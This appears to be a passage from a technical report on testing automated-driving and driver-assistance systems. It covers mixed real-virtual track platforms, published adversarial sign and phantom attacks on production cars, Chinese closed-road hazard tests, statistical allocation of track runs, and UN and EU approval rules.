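In later track tests at Mcity, Liu and colleagues drove an MKZ running Autoware among virtual city traffic. In one run, the MKZ was crossing a junction on green when a virtual car ran the red light. The MKZ slowed but still hit it. The researchers report several kinds of crash over multiple laps, consistent with their results in full simulation, but give no counts. Some agreement was likely anyway, because Autoware received a perfect object list in both settings.

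Ordinary virtual traffic would rarely produce such a run. In an earlier version of the study, Liu and colleagues explain how they make dangerous manoeuvres more frequent without distorting the estimated crash rate. At each critical moment, they pick the vehicle that poses the greatest threat and multiply the probability of its dangerous manoeuvres by 3,000, up to a cap of 10% at junctions and 1% elsewhere. They then weight the results:

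estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *c*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Here *c*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. The weight *w*ᵢ is the probability of the traffic's behaviour on ordinary roads divided by its probability in the test. If a manoeuvre is 3,000 times as likely in the test, a crash that follows it counts as 1/3,000 of a crash.

With this weighting, a tester can estimate an ordinary crash rate from deliberately hostile runs. From about 3,500 laps in full simulation, Autoware's estimated crash rate was one per 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the traffic model. The model's crash rate closely matches Michigan's, but the researchers had tuned the model to Michigan crash records, so the match is not an independent check.

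### Four metres in 200 milliseconds

The real car receives a virtual car's position after a delay. At 20 m/s, a delay of 200 milliseconds shifts the virtual car by 4 m, nearly a car length.

| Delay | Example | Shift at 20 m/s | Extra gap needed when closing at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 ms | Newer 5G link at Mcity | 0.2 m | 0.1 m |
| 31 ms | Early Mcity system, one virtual vehicle | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |
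| 102 ms | Early Mcity system, 100 virtual vehicles | 2.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 200 ms | Worked example | 4.0 m | 2.0 m |

Liu and Feng measured 31 and 102 milliseconds for messages to travel from the simulator to a second radio and back, so the one-way delays were probably shorter. The claimed 9-millisecond figure that The Autopian reported covers only the wireless connection. Simulating the traffic and drawing it into camera images takes extra time.

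In the cut-in example, the automated car needs a gap of 16.25 m. If the simulated cut-in reaches the car 200 milliseconds late, it needs 18.25 m. The error grows if the simulator also receives the real car's position 200 milliseconds late, because the virtual copy is then 4 m behind the real car. A virtual car that cuts in 20 m ahead of the copy is only 16 m ahead of the real car. With both delays, the tester would report a limit of 22.25 m, 6 m more than the true one.

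With accurate time stamps, the simulator can predict where the real car is now. If the car began braking at 8 m/s² just after sending its position, the prediction 200 milliseconds later would be wrong by only ½ × 8 × 0.2² = 0.16 m. The simulator could also plan the virtual cars' moves 200 milliseconds ahead and send them early, but those cars would then be slower to react to the real one.

Positioning errors have a similar effect. In the early Mcity tests, the position reported by the MKZ's satellite receiver sometimes drifted while the car stood still, and the simulator's map did not quite match the road.

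### VP-AutoTest

*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger platform, developed mainly at Tongji University in Shanghai. Its real road users include 14 automated cars, human-driven cars and mannequins. For high-risk tests, it has driverless vehicles with deformable foam bodies. The virtual road users include background traffic, cars steered by people in driving simulators, and cars controlled by real onboard computers.

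Roadside sensors track cars that carry no special equipment, and the platform keeps their virtual copies within 10 cm of the detected positions. The platform's clocks agree to within 10 milliseconds with the simplest synchronization method, or 50 or 10 nanoseconds with better ones. At 20 m/s, a 10-millisecond clock error amounts to 20 cm, while the nanosecond errors are negligible. Better clocks don't reduce the roadside units' latency, which is stated to be below 200 milliseconds and so still allows a shift of almost 4 m at that speed.

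For adversarial tests, a program in the cloud receives the tested car's position, speed and acceleration and directs some of the surrounding vehicles, real or virtual. If the car copes well, the program makes them more aggressive, much as Guo and colleagues raised the intensity of their opponent. Cui and colleagues present two cases:

- The tested car was turning left when a vehicle going straight sped up from 9 to 12 km/h to get through first. The tested car did not slow down to yield.
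- The tested car was merging when a vehicle in the target lane accelerated. The tested car left too little room, and the two collided side to side.

Hazardous events, defined as a time to collision below 2.5 seconds, rose from 2.64% to 5.80% under adversarial testing. Cui and colleagues don't say how many runs these figures cover. In the first case, speeds were so low that a 200-millisecond delay would have shifted the other vehicle by only about 0.7 m.

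To judge the platform's credibility, the researchers staged five ordinary situations both on the platform and with real vehicles only: following a car, changing lanes, turning left across traffic, using a roundabout and crossing a junction without lights. They aligned the recordings in time, reduced each to its main pattern of movement and compared the results on five measures. The correlations between the real-vehicle and platform runs ranged from 0.985 to 0.993. The platform uses more real road users in later tests where credibility is low and more virtual ones where it is high.

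High correlations are weak evidence here. A virtual car that was always 4 m behind its correct position would still have a correlation of 1 with the real one, and aligning the recordings in time can hide important delays. Movements also oscillated more in the mixed runs, which Cui and colleagues attribute mainly to latency and simplified models of the background vehicles. Neither adversarial case has a real-world counterpart, so the comparison doesn't show whether the merging car would also have hit a real vehicle that accelerated in the same way.

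VP-AutoTest also partly addresses the problem of safety drivers taking over too soon. When the driver takes control, the simulator copies the scene and lets the driving software continue there. In one example, the driver gave way to an oncoming vehicle during a left turn. In the simulated continuation, the software went first and the other vehicle slowed down. This suggests the takeover was unnecessary, but only if a real driver would have yielded as the simulated one did.

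### MetAdv

*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different team led from Beihang University in Beijing, presents a platform that combines hostile traffic with attacks on perception. The platform's top layer generates attacks and controls the evaluation, the middle layer runs the scene in the CARLA simulator, and the bottom layer passes driving commands from the simulation to physical vehicles.

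To create hostile traffic, a large language model picks a road user whose behaviour could threaten the tested car. The program then adds other vehicles on paths that make a collision more likely. Testers can combine this traffic with 23 digital attacks, which make small changes to sensor data, or ten "physical" ones, which are camouflage patterns for objects such as cars. MetAdv renders these patterns in simulation, so the tests don't show how a printed pattern would look to a real camera in sunlight.

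The researchers' list of compatible systems consists of two driving platforms (Apollo and openpilot), two small laboratory robots, and production cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, Xpeng and Luxeed. The production cars have driver assistance, not an ADS. The paper is a three-page description of a demonstration and gives no run counts or failure rates for any of them. It also doesn't explain how altered sensor data would get into a closed car such as a Tesla. Some of the digital attacks, including the widely used FGSM and PGD, require the target network's gradient, so an outsider would have to compute these attacks on a substitute network.

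For real vehicles, MetAdv records each time the human driver takes over and proposes comparing takeover rates to judge how well a system resists attacks. Those rates depend partly on how nervous the driver is.

### Forecast savings

Most published savings are forecasts. Mcity's *Combining real and virtual worlds improves driverless vehicle testing* (2018) claimed that augmented reality could speed up testing by 1,000 to 100,000 times and cut costs, apart from the price of the vehicles, to almost zero. Liu and Feng expected carmakers and their suppliers to save millions of dollars per vehicle platform. Neither source supports its figures with a timed or costed comparison.

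At Mcity's current prices, the saving per run appears smaller. Removing the second car and its driver cuts the non-member day rate from $13,020 to $9,956. If half of the runs end in collisions, virtual traffic also avoids the slow resets, so the tester gets 48 runs a day instead of 32. The cost per run then falls from $407 to $207, before any charge for the simulation system. Most of the $207 is track hire.

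Fitting more tests into each hour would save more. Waabi, which develops automated trucks, alters live camera and lidar data on board as its truck drives around a closed track. Its chief executive, Urtasun (2025), says in *The ultimate driving test for AI* that this takes a few milliseconds and that one scenario can follow another without a pause. Tech Brew's *How Waabi is combining reality and simulations to test AVs* (2025) reports thousands of tests per day. If one truck did 2,000 tests in eight hours, each would last about 14 seconds, so either a "test" is a brief encounter during a continuous drive or several trucks share the work.

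Waabi can test a real car among virtual traffic because it controls its own software. An outside tester needs a way to send virtual traffic into the car. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla at Mcity using physical dummies on robotic platforms, and sent the car no data.

### Which failures virtual traffic can reveal

Mixed tests are good at finding faults in planning, braking and control, including some that full simulation misses. In one VP-AutoTest run, three real and three virtual cars drove through a junction using a method that had worked well in simulation. One real car slowed more gently than its simulated version had, which made another car brake suddenly in the middle of the junction.

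Virtual traffic can't show how real sensors respond to real objects, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes or a car that reflects low sun. Blending virtual objects into the sensor data tests more of the system than supplying an object list, but the added object looks only as realistic as the simulator can make it. The tester also has to add it to every sensor's data. If a virtual car appears in the camera image but not in the lidar or radar data, the system might treat it as a false detection.

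At GoMentum, virtual traffic sent as an object list could have exposed the prediction and planning faults behind five of the six unsafe runs. But it would probably have hidden the detection failure that led to the only collision with the dummy, because the list would have given Apollo the pedestrian's position throughout.

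## What have physical tests of real cars revealed?

Outside testers have mostly studied driver assistance, because anyone can buy or rent a car that has it. Attack patterns that fooled research models have rarely worked on these cars, which have had far more trouble with ordinary hazards. In 2025 tests on a closed Chinese motorway, cars using driver assistance failed about three in four runs.

### Altered signs, phantoms and lane markings

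The best-known early demonstrations date from 2019 and 2020. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis and colleagues reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial sign-recognition system in real driving. They called it the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that small markings on the road led a Tesla towards the oncoming lane. The lab had also broken into the car's computer and studied its software, so it knew far more than a black-box tester would.

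In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee made a small change to a 35 mph sign. The Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the cruise control began to speed the car up. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi and colleagues (2020) used a projector and a digital billboard to show images of pedestrians and road signs, some for less than a second. A Tesla and an add-on Mobileye unit treated them as real.

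It is hard to tell what the makers changed in response. McAfee found that a newer Mobileye camera did not make the same mistake, and Tesla had stopped fitting Mobileye cameras in 2016, but both changes came before McAfee published its attack.

### Why do attacks on research models fail on products?

Each of these demonstrations used only one or two products. The broader study by Wang, Xie and colleagues covered four car models and three published sticker attacks, and only two of 30 combinations worked. The attacks were RP2, which is the Eykholt and colleagues attack described earlier, and two later ones, SIB and FTE. The table compares each attack's transfer between research models with its results on the cars.

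| Attack | Transfer reported in the original paper | Transfer measured by Wang, Xie and colleagues | The same, calculated for a car that remembers signs | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

The attack with the best published record did worst, even though its inventors had reported success on an unnamed production car. The researchers had to rebuild all three attacks because the original code was not public. Errors in rebuilding them are unlikely to explain the result, since the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the published ones or better under the original conditions.

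The researchers suspect that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason for the failures. To test this memory, they showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds.

Such a memory defeats an attack that works only at some distances. Against a research model whose design the attacker knew, RP2 hid a stop sign in nearly every image taken from beyond 20 m, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 m. Its average success rate over all distances was 57%. Wang, Xie and colleagues calculated that RP2 would keep the sign hidden for a whole approach only 6.6% of the time.

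However, memory doesn't explain the differences between the cars. The one model without it resisted all six stop-sign patterns. Both successful attacks were on a model with memory, and they hid the stop sign in all three runs, but none of the patterns hid a speed-limit sign from that model. The researchers suggest that makers may tune detection separately for each type of sign, or set it to avoid false alarms. They could not check either idea without access to the cars' software.

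The test conditions may also have favoured the cars. At the test speed of 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the 50 m approach, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. The cameras therefore had longer to detect the sign, and the same stickers might work better at normal speeds. Chance may also have affected the results, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three of its runs one time in eight. More runs would have taken so long that the lighting changed.

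Memory makes it easier for an attacker to fake a sign than to hide one. By a similar calculation, SIB's false-sign version would succeed 64% of the time against research models it was not built on. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all sales of the brands concerned and assumes that every model used the same system as the one tested. The researchers reported their findings to the makers and agreed not to identify the cars, so owners can't tell whether their car was the vulnerable one or whether its maker has fixed it.

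Testing a component without the car allows many more trials. Jendrny's bachelor's thesis, *Einsatz von Hardware-in-the-loop Systemen*, written in cooperation with Germany's federal cybersecurity office, connected a commercial sign-recognition system to a hardware-in-the-loop rig, treated it as a black box, and compared it with several neural networks. Some patterns that altered only 1% of the pixels fooled every system, and attacks transferred to real speed-limit signs also caused misreadings. The thesis tested how the systems classified signs, but did not test how a car behaves as it approaches one.

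### Fifteen hazards on closed roads

In July 2025, the Chinese car-information service Dongchedi tested driver assistance without any attack patterns. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, backs the service, according to TechNode (2025). Dongchedi staged six hazards for 36 cars on a closed motorway, then nine more for 26 cars on closed city roads. Mannequins and mock vehicles stood in for some of the road users.

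According to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025), Dongchedi used real roads partly because some driver-assistance functions work only there. An outside tester who rents a track may therefore be unable to switch on the function they want to test.

ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that the cars passed 44 of 183 motorway runs (24%) and 103 of 233 city runs (44%), and that no car passed every hazard. Testing all 36 cars on all six motorway hazards would have taken 216 runs, but some cars were too badly damaged to continue. For some of the harder hazards, Dongchedi also ran only the best car from each brand, which probably raised the pass rate.

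Results for individual hazards come from Luo's (2025) *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response*, the motorway report, and Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*.

| Hazard | Road | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truck partly in the lane at roadworks, at night | Motorway | 47% of cars avoided it |
| Boar running across | Motorway | One car avoided it |
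| Children running out | City | 58% of cars stopped safely |
| Scooter moving into the car's lane | City | 38% of cars passed |
| Broken-down car on a roundabout | City | Every car avoided a collision |

Two Teslas, a Model 3 and a Model X, did best on the motorway, each passing five of the six hazard tests. The Model X drove into the roadworks and the Model 3 hit the boar, although Electrek says they had the same driver-assistance system. Aito's top model, the M9, failed the truck test that the cheaper M7 passed.

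Differences like these could easily arise by chance when each car attempts each hazard once. If two cars each had a two-in-three chance of passing any hazard, their scores out of six would differ by two or more about 36% of the time. The Teslas' combined lead is harder to attribute to chance. They passed 10 of 12 motorway runs, while the other cars passed 34 of 171, or 20%. Unequal test conditions could still explain part of that gap.

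Luo reports that every car had a single attempt at each hazard, but Electrek describes a second attempt at the roundabout. On its first attempt, the Model 3 avoided a collision by driving into the cycle lane. On the second, it took the correct route and gave way. Ten attempts at every hazard would have shown how often each car fails, but would have required about 4,160 runs, or 87 eight-hour days at ten minutes per run.

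### Objections to the Dongchedi tests

Bloggers complained that speeds and following distances differed between cars. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a one-second delay needs 103 m to stop from about 120 km/h, the motorway test speed Visor gives, and 118 m from 130 km/h. A small difference in speed could therefore decide whether a car hits a stationary vehicle.

Differences in following distance made the test unfair if the testers chose the distances, because the cars then faced different tests. But if the driver-assistance system set the distance, following too closely is one of its faults and should count against it. Electrek says Dongchedi's driver often remarked that the cars were following too closely, which suggests that the systems set the distance in at least some runs.

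Other critics said the hazards were too extreme, or alleged that someone had interfered with the cars or blocked a sensor. Every hazard was avoided by at least one car, so none was impossible to avoid, although the boar nearly was. Dongchedi said that it had used standard conditions and that the results applied only to the situations it had staged.

The makers' public replies were milder. Luo reports that Aito and Luxeed, two brands that work with Huawei, acknowledged the test but declined to comment. A Tesla vice-president said rankings were not the focus. An executive at Voyah, which did not take part, said the tests had exposed a shared weakness in recognising unusual obstacles. *Geely, Great Wall, and Aito Question Battery Life Tests* (Zhang, 2023) reports that in an earlier dispute, over winter battery range, makers criticised Dongchedi's methods more openly, complaining of unequal conditions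 and contrived situations.

Dongchedi did not adjust the hazards to find each car's limit. A car that hit the stationary vehicle at 120 km/h might have avoided it at 110 km/h, or only at 60 km/h. An adversarial tester could have used the same set-up to test fewer cars and learn more about each one by adjusting the hazards in steps.

### Other rankings

Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) took a different view of Tesla. Euro NCAP graded four of nine cars "Very Good" but said that Tesla and Volvo could do better. Its grades reflect both how well a system keeps the driver engaged and how well it backs the driver up in an emergency. Euro NCAP also considers the name "Autopilot" misleading. A car can therefore do well in staged hazards and still score poorly on driver engagement.

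The British magazine Auto Express compared driver assistance in seven popular models in 2026. The Chinese brands Jaecoo and Leapmotor came last, and Tesla also drew criticism, according to the Israeli news site Walla (*הסינים וטסלה בתחתית*, 2026).

### Predicting a cut-in

Most of the motorway hazards tested whether a car could react in time. The EU-funded BRAVE project examined whether a car could do better by predicting what other road users would do next. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues tested a University of Alcalá research car equipped with lidar, radar and cameras at the UTAC proving ground in France. This was not a black-box test, because the researchers had built the prediction software themselves.

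In one test, the car drove at 50 km/h while a dummy car travelling at 10 km/h moved into its lane. The prediction software recognised lane changes after 0.77 seconds on average, compared with 1.56 seconds for a simpler method that extrapolates movement. At those speeds, the car gets almost 9 m closer to the dummy in the time saved. The software had taken 0.65 seconds on recorded video, which is fairly close to the track result.

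UTAC, which also tests cars for Euro NCAP, reported that this vehicle was the only one to avoid a collision without human help in the hardest cut-in. The paper does not name the production cars it was compared with or say how many runs any vehicle made, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Prediction made no difference in some other tests. When a pedestrian dummy came out from behind a parked car, there was nothing to predict until the dummy appeared. The cyclist dummy could not turn its head, raise an arm or lean, so it gave no sign of what it would do next.

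The researchers concluded that standard track tests are too easy and too narrow. The dummies are easy to detect because they move stiffly in straight lines, usually one at a time and against an empty background. They also don't react to the car. The tests mostly measure last-second reactions, so a car gets little credit for slowing early because it has correctly interpreted the situation. The researchers recommend less regular movements, more varied clothing and several dummies at once. To study interaction safely, they suggest putting real people in a simulated environment with the automated car.

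They also recommend testing cars with manoeuvres that turn out to be harmless. At a junction, their car slowed for a dummy car that might have crossed its path, then sped up about two seconds later when it predicted that the dummy would turn away. Without such tests, a car that stops for everything could get a perfect score. In Dongchedi's first city test, the Xiaomi SU7 Ultra avoided a crash only because it became confused and stopped at the entrance to a roundabout.

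### What only the whole car shows

Outsiders can discover some behaviour, such as sign memory, only by testing the product itself. A research model that labels single images has no such memory, and the makers do not publish how sign memory works in their products.

The Leapmotor C10 drove into the back of the truck at night, even though it has lidar, which works in the dark. Without access to the car's internal data, nobody can tell whether the lidar missed the truck or the software ignored what it had detected. The Teslas, which rely on cameras alone, did better overall, but this doesn't show that cameras are better than lidar, especially as none of the tests took place in heavy rain or fog.

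Testing a complete car also reveals conflicts between functions. Some cars that had passed Dongchedi's earlier tests of automatic emergency braking did worse with full driver assistance switched on. One Xiaomi SU7 indicated that it was starting an emergency stop, briefly stopped slowing down, then braked again and crashed. A tester who checked only the warning would have recorded a correct response. Many cars also swerved before they braked, even with traffic beside them, which left them too little time to stop.

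A small difference in brake delay can change the result of a close test. In the BRAVE test with the hidden pedestrian, the car set its target speed to zero as soon as it detected the dummy. It was travelling at 40 km/h and stopped 3 cm short. If the brakes had responded 10 milliseconds later, the car would have travelled another 11 cm and hit the dummy. A simulation with slightly slower brakes would therefore have recorded a collision.

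Physical tests also show what a car does after something goes wrong. On Dongchedi's city course, some systems switched themselves off during a sharp U-turn. Six cars missed their exit and kept circling the roundabout. Many drove on after a collision until the human driver stepped in, including a Denza Z9 that had run over a child mannequin. All of these cars rely on the human driver as the fallback. An automated driving system would have to recognise the collision and stop by itself, and a test of driver assistance can't show whether it would.

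## How should a test budget be divided, and what may an auditor conclude?

Suppose a tester has simulated 1,000 cases, 50 of which failed, and can do 60 runs on the track. If all 60 runs go to the simulated failures, the tester will find out which of them are real but learn nothing about the 950 passes. The tester would therefore miss any false confidence, meaning a simulated pass that would fail on the track.

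### Sixty track runs

One reasonable division gives 20 runs to simulated failures, 20 to passes near the pass-fail boundary, and 20 to passes picked at random from the rest.

The simulated failures are the most likely to reveal real faults that the maker can fix. If failures recur at the rate Fremont and colleagues measured at GoMentum, 12 or 13 of the 20 would fail again on the track. Runs near the boundary show how far the simulated limit is from the real one.

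The random passes can reveal failures that nobody had reason to expect. If 5% of these passes are wrong, 20 runs find at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. The probability is 0.40 with 10 runs and 0.95 with 60. The choice has to be random, because a tester who picks suspicious-looking passes will mostly pick cases that resemble known failures. If all 20 runs pass, up to 14% of the group could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Showing that the error rate is below 5% would take the 59 runs calculated earlier, almost the whole budget.

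Here is an invented set of results, in which 150 of the passes lie near the boundary.

| Group | Simulated cases | Track runs | Track failures | Estimated failures in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated failures | 50 | 20 | 12 | 30 |
| Passes near the boundary | 150 | 20 | 4 | 30 |
| Other passes | 800 | 20 | 1 | 40 |

The car failed 17 of its 60 runs, or 28%, but this overstates its failure rate over the 1,000 cases because the tester deliberately chose many difficult ones. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of about 100 failures, or 10%. The simulator found only 30 of them. The estimate is also fragile because its largest share comes from a group with only one failure on the track. A second failure there would raise the estimate to 14%.

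A tester who mainly wants an accurate failure rate should move runs to the largest group.

| Division of the 60 runs | Failures expected on the track | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in each group | 17 | 4.2 percentage points |
| 6 simulated failures, 14 near the boundary, 40 other passes | 8 | 3.3 percentage points |
| 60 picked at random from all 1,000 cases | 6 | 3.9 percentage points |

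The even division finds the most faults but gives the least accurate estimate of the failure rate. The tester can't calculate the best division in advance, because it depends on the failure rates the runs are meant to measure. A practical compromise is to do ten runs in each group and then decide how to use the other 30. If several of the ten randomly chosen cases that passed in the simulator fail on the track, the simulator is a poor guide and the tester should stop using it to choose cases.

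Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice*, note that the UN's assessment method gives limited practical guidance on acceptance criteria or on how to divide tests between settings. They demonstrate a more explicit process with a truck that reverses its trailer into a loading dock, assigning tests to the CARLA simulator, a scale model or a full-size truck. The process requires the tester to set coverage targets and a stopping rule.

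### Borrowing precision from simulation

Simulated runs can also make an estimate from the track more precise, through a technique that statisticians call a control variate. Suppose the tester wants to know how close the car comes to a pedestrian, on average, over all 1,000 cases. The tester picks some of the cases at random, runs them on the track and looks up the simulated distances for the same cases. The estimate is

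*ȳ* − *β*(*x̄* − *μ*)

where *ȳ* is the average distance on the track, *x̄* is the simulated average for the same cases and *μ* is the simulated average for all 1,000. The factor *β* is the typical change in the track distance when the simulated distance changes by one metre.

If the track tests average 3.0 m, and the simulated results average 3.4 m for the same cases but 4.0 m for all cases, the tester happened to pick harder cases than average. With *β* = 0.8, the corrected estimate is 3.0 − 0.8 × (3.4 − 4.0) = 3.48 m.

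For this to work, the simulator has to rank cases in much the same order as the track does, but its distances don't have to be accurate. If it made every distance 1 m too long, *x̄* and *μ* would both rise by 1 m and the error would cancel. With abundant simulated runs and the best *β*, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and track results.

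| Correlation *ρ* | Remaining variance | Value of 60 track runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.85 | 70 runs |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 80 runs |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 316 runs |

At a correlation of 0.9, the tester gets the precision of 256 extra runs, which would cost about $69,000 at Mcity's non-member rates. In the invented results above, simulated and track verdicts have a correlation of 0.38, which saves only about ten runs. Distances or speeds will probably correlate better than pass/fail verdicts.

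Twenty matched runs are too few to measure the correlation well. If the measured value were 0.9, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96, and the remaining variance anywhere from 0.08 to 0.42. The correlation may also change under attack. On Stocco and colleagues' model car, the calculated pattern caused far more failures in simulation than on the physical track, so a correlation measured in ordinary driving would not have been reliable for predicting the attack's effect on the track.

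### A sign classifier that failed its audit

An auditor needs requirements to judge such results against. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT drew up 50 requirements for driving systems that use neural networks. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues explain in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* how they adapted existing safety and security standards, and they try out three of the requirements on a traffic-sign classifier.

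They chose sign recognition from ten possible uses because it was easy to test and attack. Lane keeping and detecting other road users matter more for safety but would have taken more work. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on photographs of 43 types of German sign.

| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance stays acceptable in the worst case | 2,580 images with artificial heavy rain; over 90% correct needed | Fail, with 79% |
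| The same, with an attack as the worst case | Digital PGD attack | Fail, with 21% |
| Training and test images are independent | Inspection of documents and code | Pass |
| The network's decisions can be explained | Maps of the image areas that influenced each decision | Pass |

With 2,580 images, the gap between 79% and 90% is too large to be due to chance. The verdict depends much more on the threshold and on how closely the artificial rain resembles real rain than on chance. Alagarswamy and colleagues chose 90% only to demonstrate the procedure, and say specialists would have to justify both the threshold and the artificial rain for a real product.

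The network passed the explanation test because its decisions depended mostly on the centre of the image, where the sign is. It still misread about one sign in five in the rain, so relying on the right part of the image does not guarantee a correct reading. A black-box auditor could not have run the explanation test or the PGD attack, or checked the training images, because all three require inside access.

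The test covered only the classifier, which received images already cropped to the sign, so it can't show whether a car would brake too late. Alagarswamy and colleagues call for tests with real hardware at test facilities, on more complete systems and eventually on industry products. They also consider physical attacks a larger threat than the digital attack they used.

According to B2B Cyber Security, the same partners planned to develop concrete test criteria in a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, due to run until September 2024. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area*, an undated page that describes the field as of early 2023, presents the first project's results as a step towards a technical guideline and lists no results from the follow-up. The first project's 50 requirements were a proposal, supported by a trial on images.

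### Attack on the track, traffic in the simulator

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing for Security-Informed Safety of Automated Driving Systems*, propose a method for independent auditors that needs a real car but no real traffic. VALU3S's *Assessment of cybersecurity-informed safety*, a description from a European research project, sets out the steps:

1. The auditor uses the maker's description to place the system in a class, such as automated lane keeping, so that several makers' products can take the same tests.
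2. The auditor chooses attacks that suit the class and its sensors, carries them out on a test track and records how the car reacts. It might brake, switch off some functions or fall back to a safe stop.
3. A simulator combines each recorded reaction with critical traffic situations and checks whether it would be dangerous there.
4. The auditor checks whether the attacks and situations cover enough, adds more if necessary, and selects the critical combinations for physical certification tests.

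For example, suppose a false lidar object makes a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) brake at 8 m/s² until it stops, which takes 25 m. On an empty track, the car simply stops, but the simulator adds a truck following 40 m behind at the same speed. The truck's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², so the truck needs 30 + 40 = 70 m to stop. It has only 40 + 25 = 65 m, and hits the car at about 25 km/h. This combination would be a good candidate for a physical test with a soft target.

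This method could greatly reduce the number of track runs. Ten attacks in 500 traffic situations make 5,000 combinations, but the auditor needs only ten track runs to record the reactions, or 30 if each attack is run three times. VALU3S presents the method as a way to build confidence and to compare how well different systems withstand attacks, though it doesn't cover every possible combination.

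VALU3S also lists two weaknesses: nobody has shown that the simulations are valid, and there is no established way to record a car's reaction in a form the simulator can use. The second is a serious obstacle because the car's reaction may depend on the traffic. A car that braked fully on an empty track might brake more gently with a truck close behind it, or swerve into a free lane. A simulation using the empty-track recording would then predict the wrong outcome.

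### UN and EU rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, WP.29, voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries with other systems, including the United States.

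UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries concerned six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. Guidance on applying it could follow in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

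Both UN texts build on a method that combines audits, simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after sale, as Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues (2025) describe in *D6.3 Lessons learned and policy recommendations*. The manufacturer compiles the evidence into a safety case. Foretellix, which sells testing software, writes in its blog post *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that assessors under the UN Regulation check whether the "combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" supports the safety case. A gap in the track tests can therefore be acceptable if simulation or road tests cover it. Authorities may also demand demonstrations, audits or extra tests, according to *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft technical regulation by the law firm Sidley.

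The EU's rules of 2022 already apply, and they are more specific about physical tests. The European Commission requires several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Audit | The authority assesses the safety concept and the maker's safety management, whose certificate lasts at most three years |
| Simulation | The maker must show that the tools are credible; approval may not rest on simulation alone |
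| Track tests | Lane keeping, lane changes, obstacles, following another vehicle, cut-ins and others, where they fall within the ODD |
| Road tests | Different road layouts, traffic rules and parking |
| Reports after sale | The maker reports serious events without delay and sends yearly figures per hour or kilometre |

The authority must carry out or witness the physical tests. For cut-ins, it must include some collisions that the car can avoid and some that it can't. Under the regulation, testers should also avoid significant damage to the vehicle if they can check the same point in another way, which discourages repeated collisions. The regulation's list of physical tests doesn't specify a number of repetitions or a tolerated failure probability, so a car could meet the requirements without anyone measuring an operational limit.

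The list also omits altered signs and false sensor signals. The manufacturer must show that perception is robust to sensor malfunctions and bad conditions, but cybersecurity falls mainly under a separate approval, UN Regulation No. 155. Alagarswamy and colleagues found that this regulation did not address weaknesses specific to neural networks. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that the EU AI Act's requirements for robustness and cybersecurity will apply to vehicles only through changes to the vehicle rules.

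In March 2026, the EU added detailed tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward allowing makers to sell such cars in unlimited numbers, whereas the earlier scheme for driverless vehicles allowed 1,500 registrations per type per year. In one test, the authority takes the smallest object the car must detect and places it in up to eight locations, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The maker specifies the object, but the authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can add conditions.

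### Tests that makers can prepare for

A published list like this is fair because every maker knows what to expect and every car faces much the same test. If a maker disputes a result, the authority can repeat the run. Results are harder to defend without this consistency, as the objections to Dongchedi's tests show. In those tests, speeds and following distances reportedly differed between cars.

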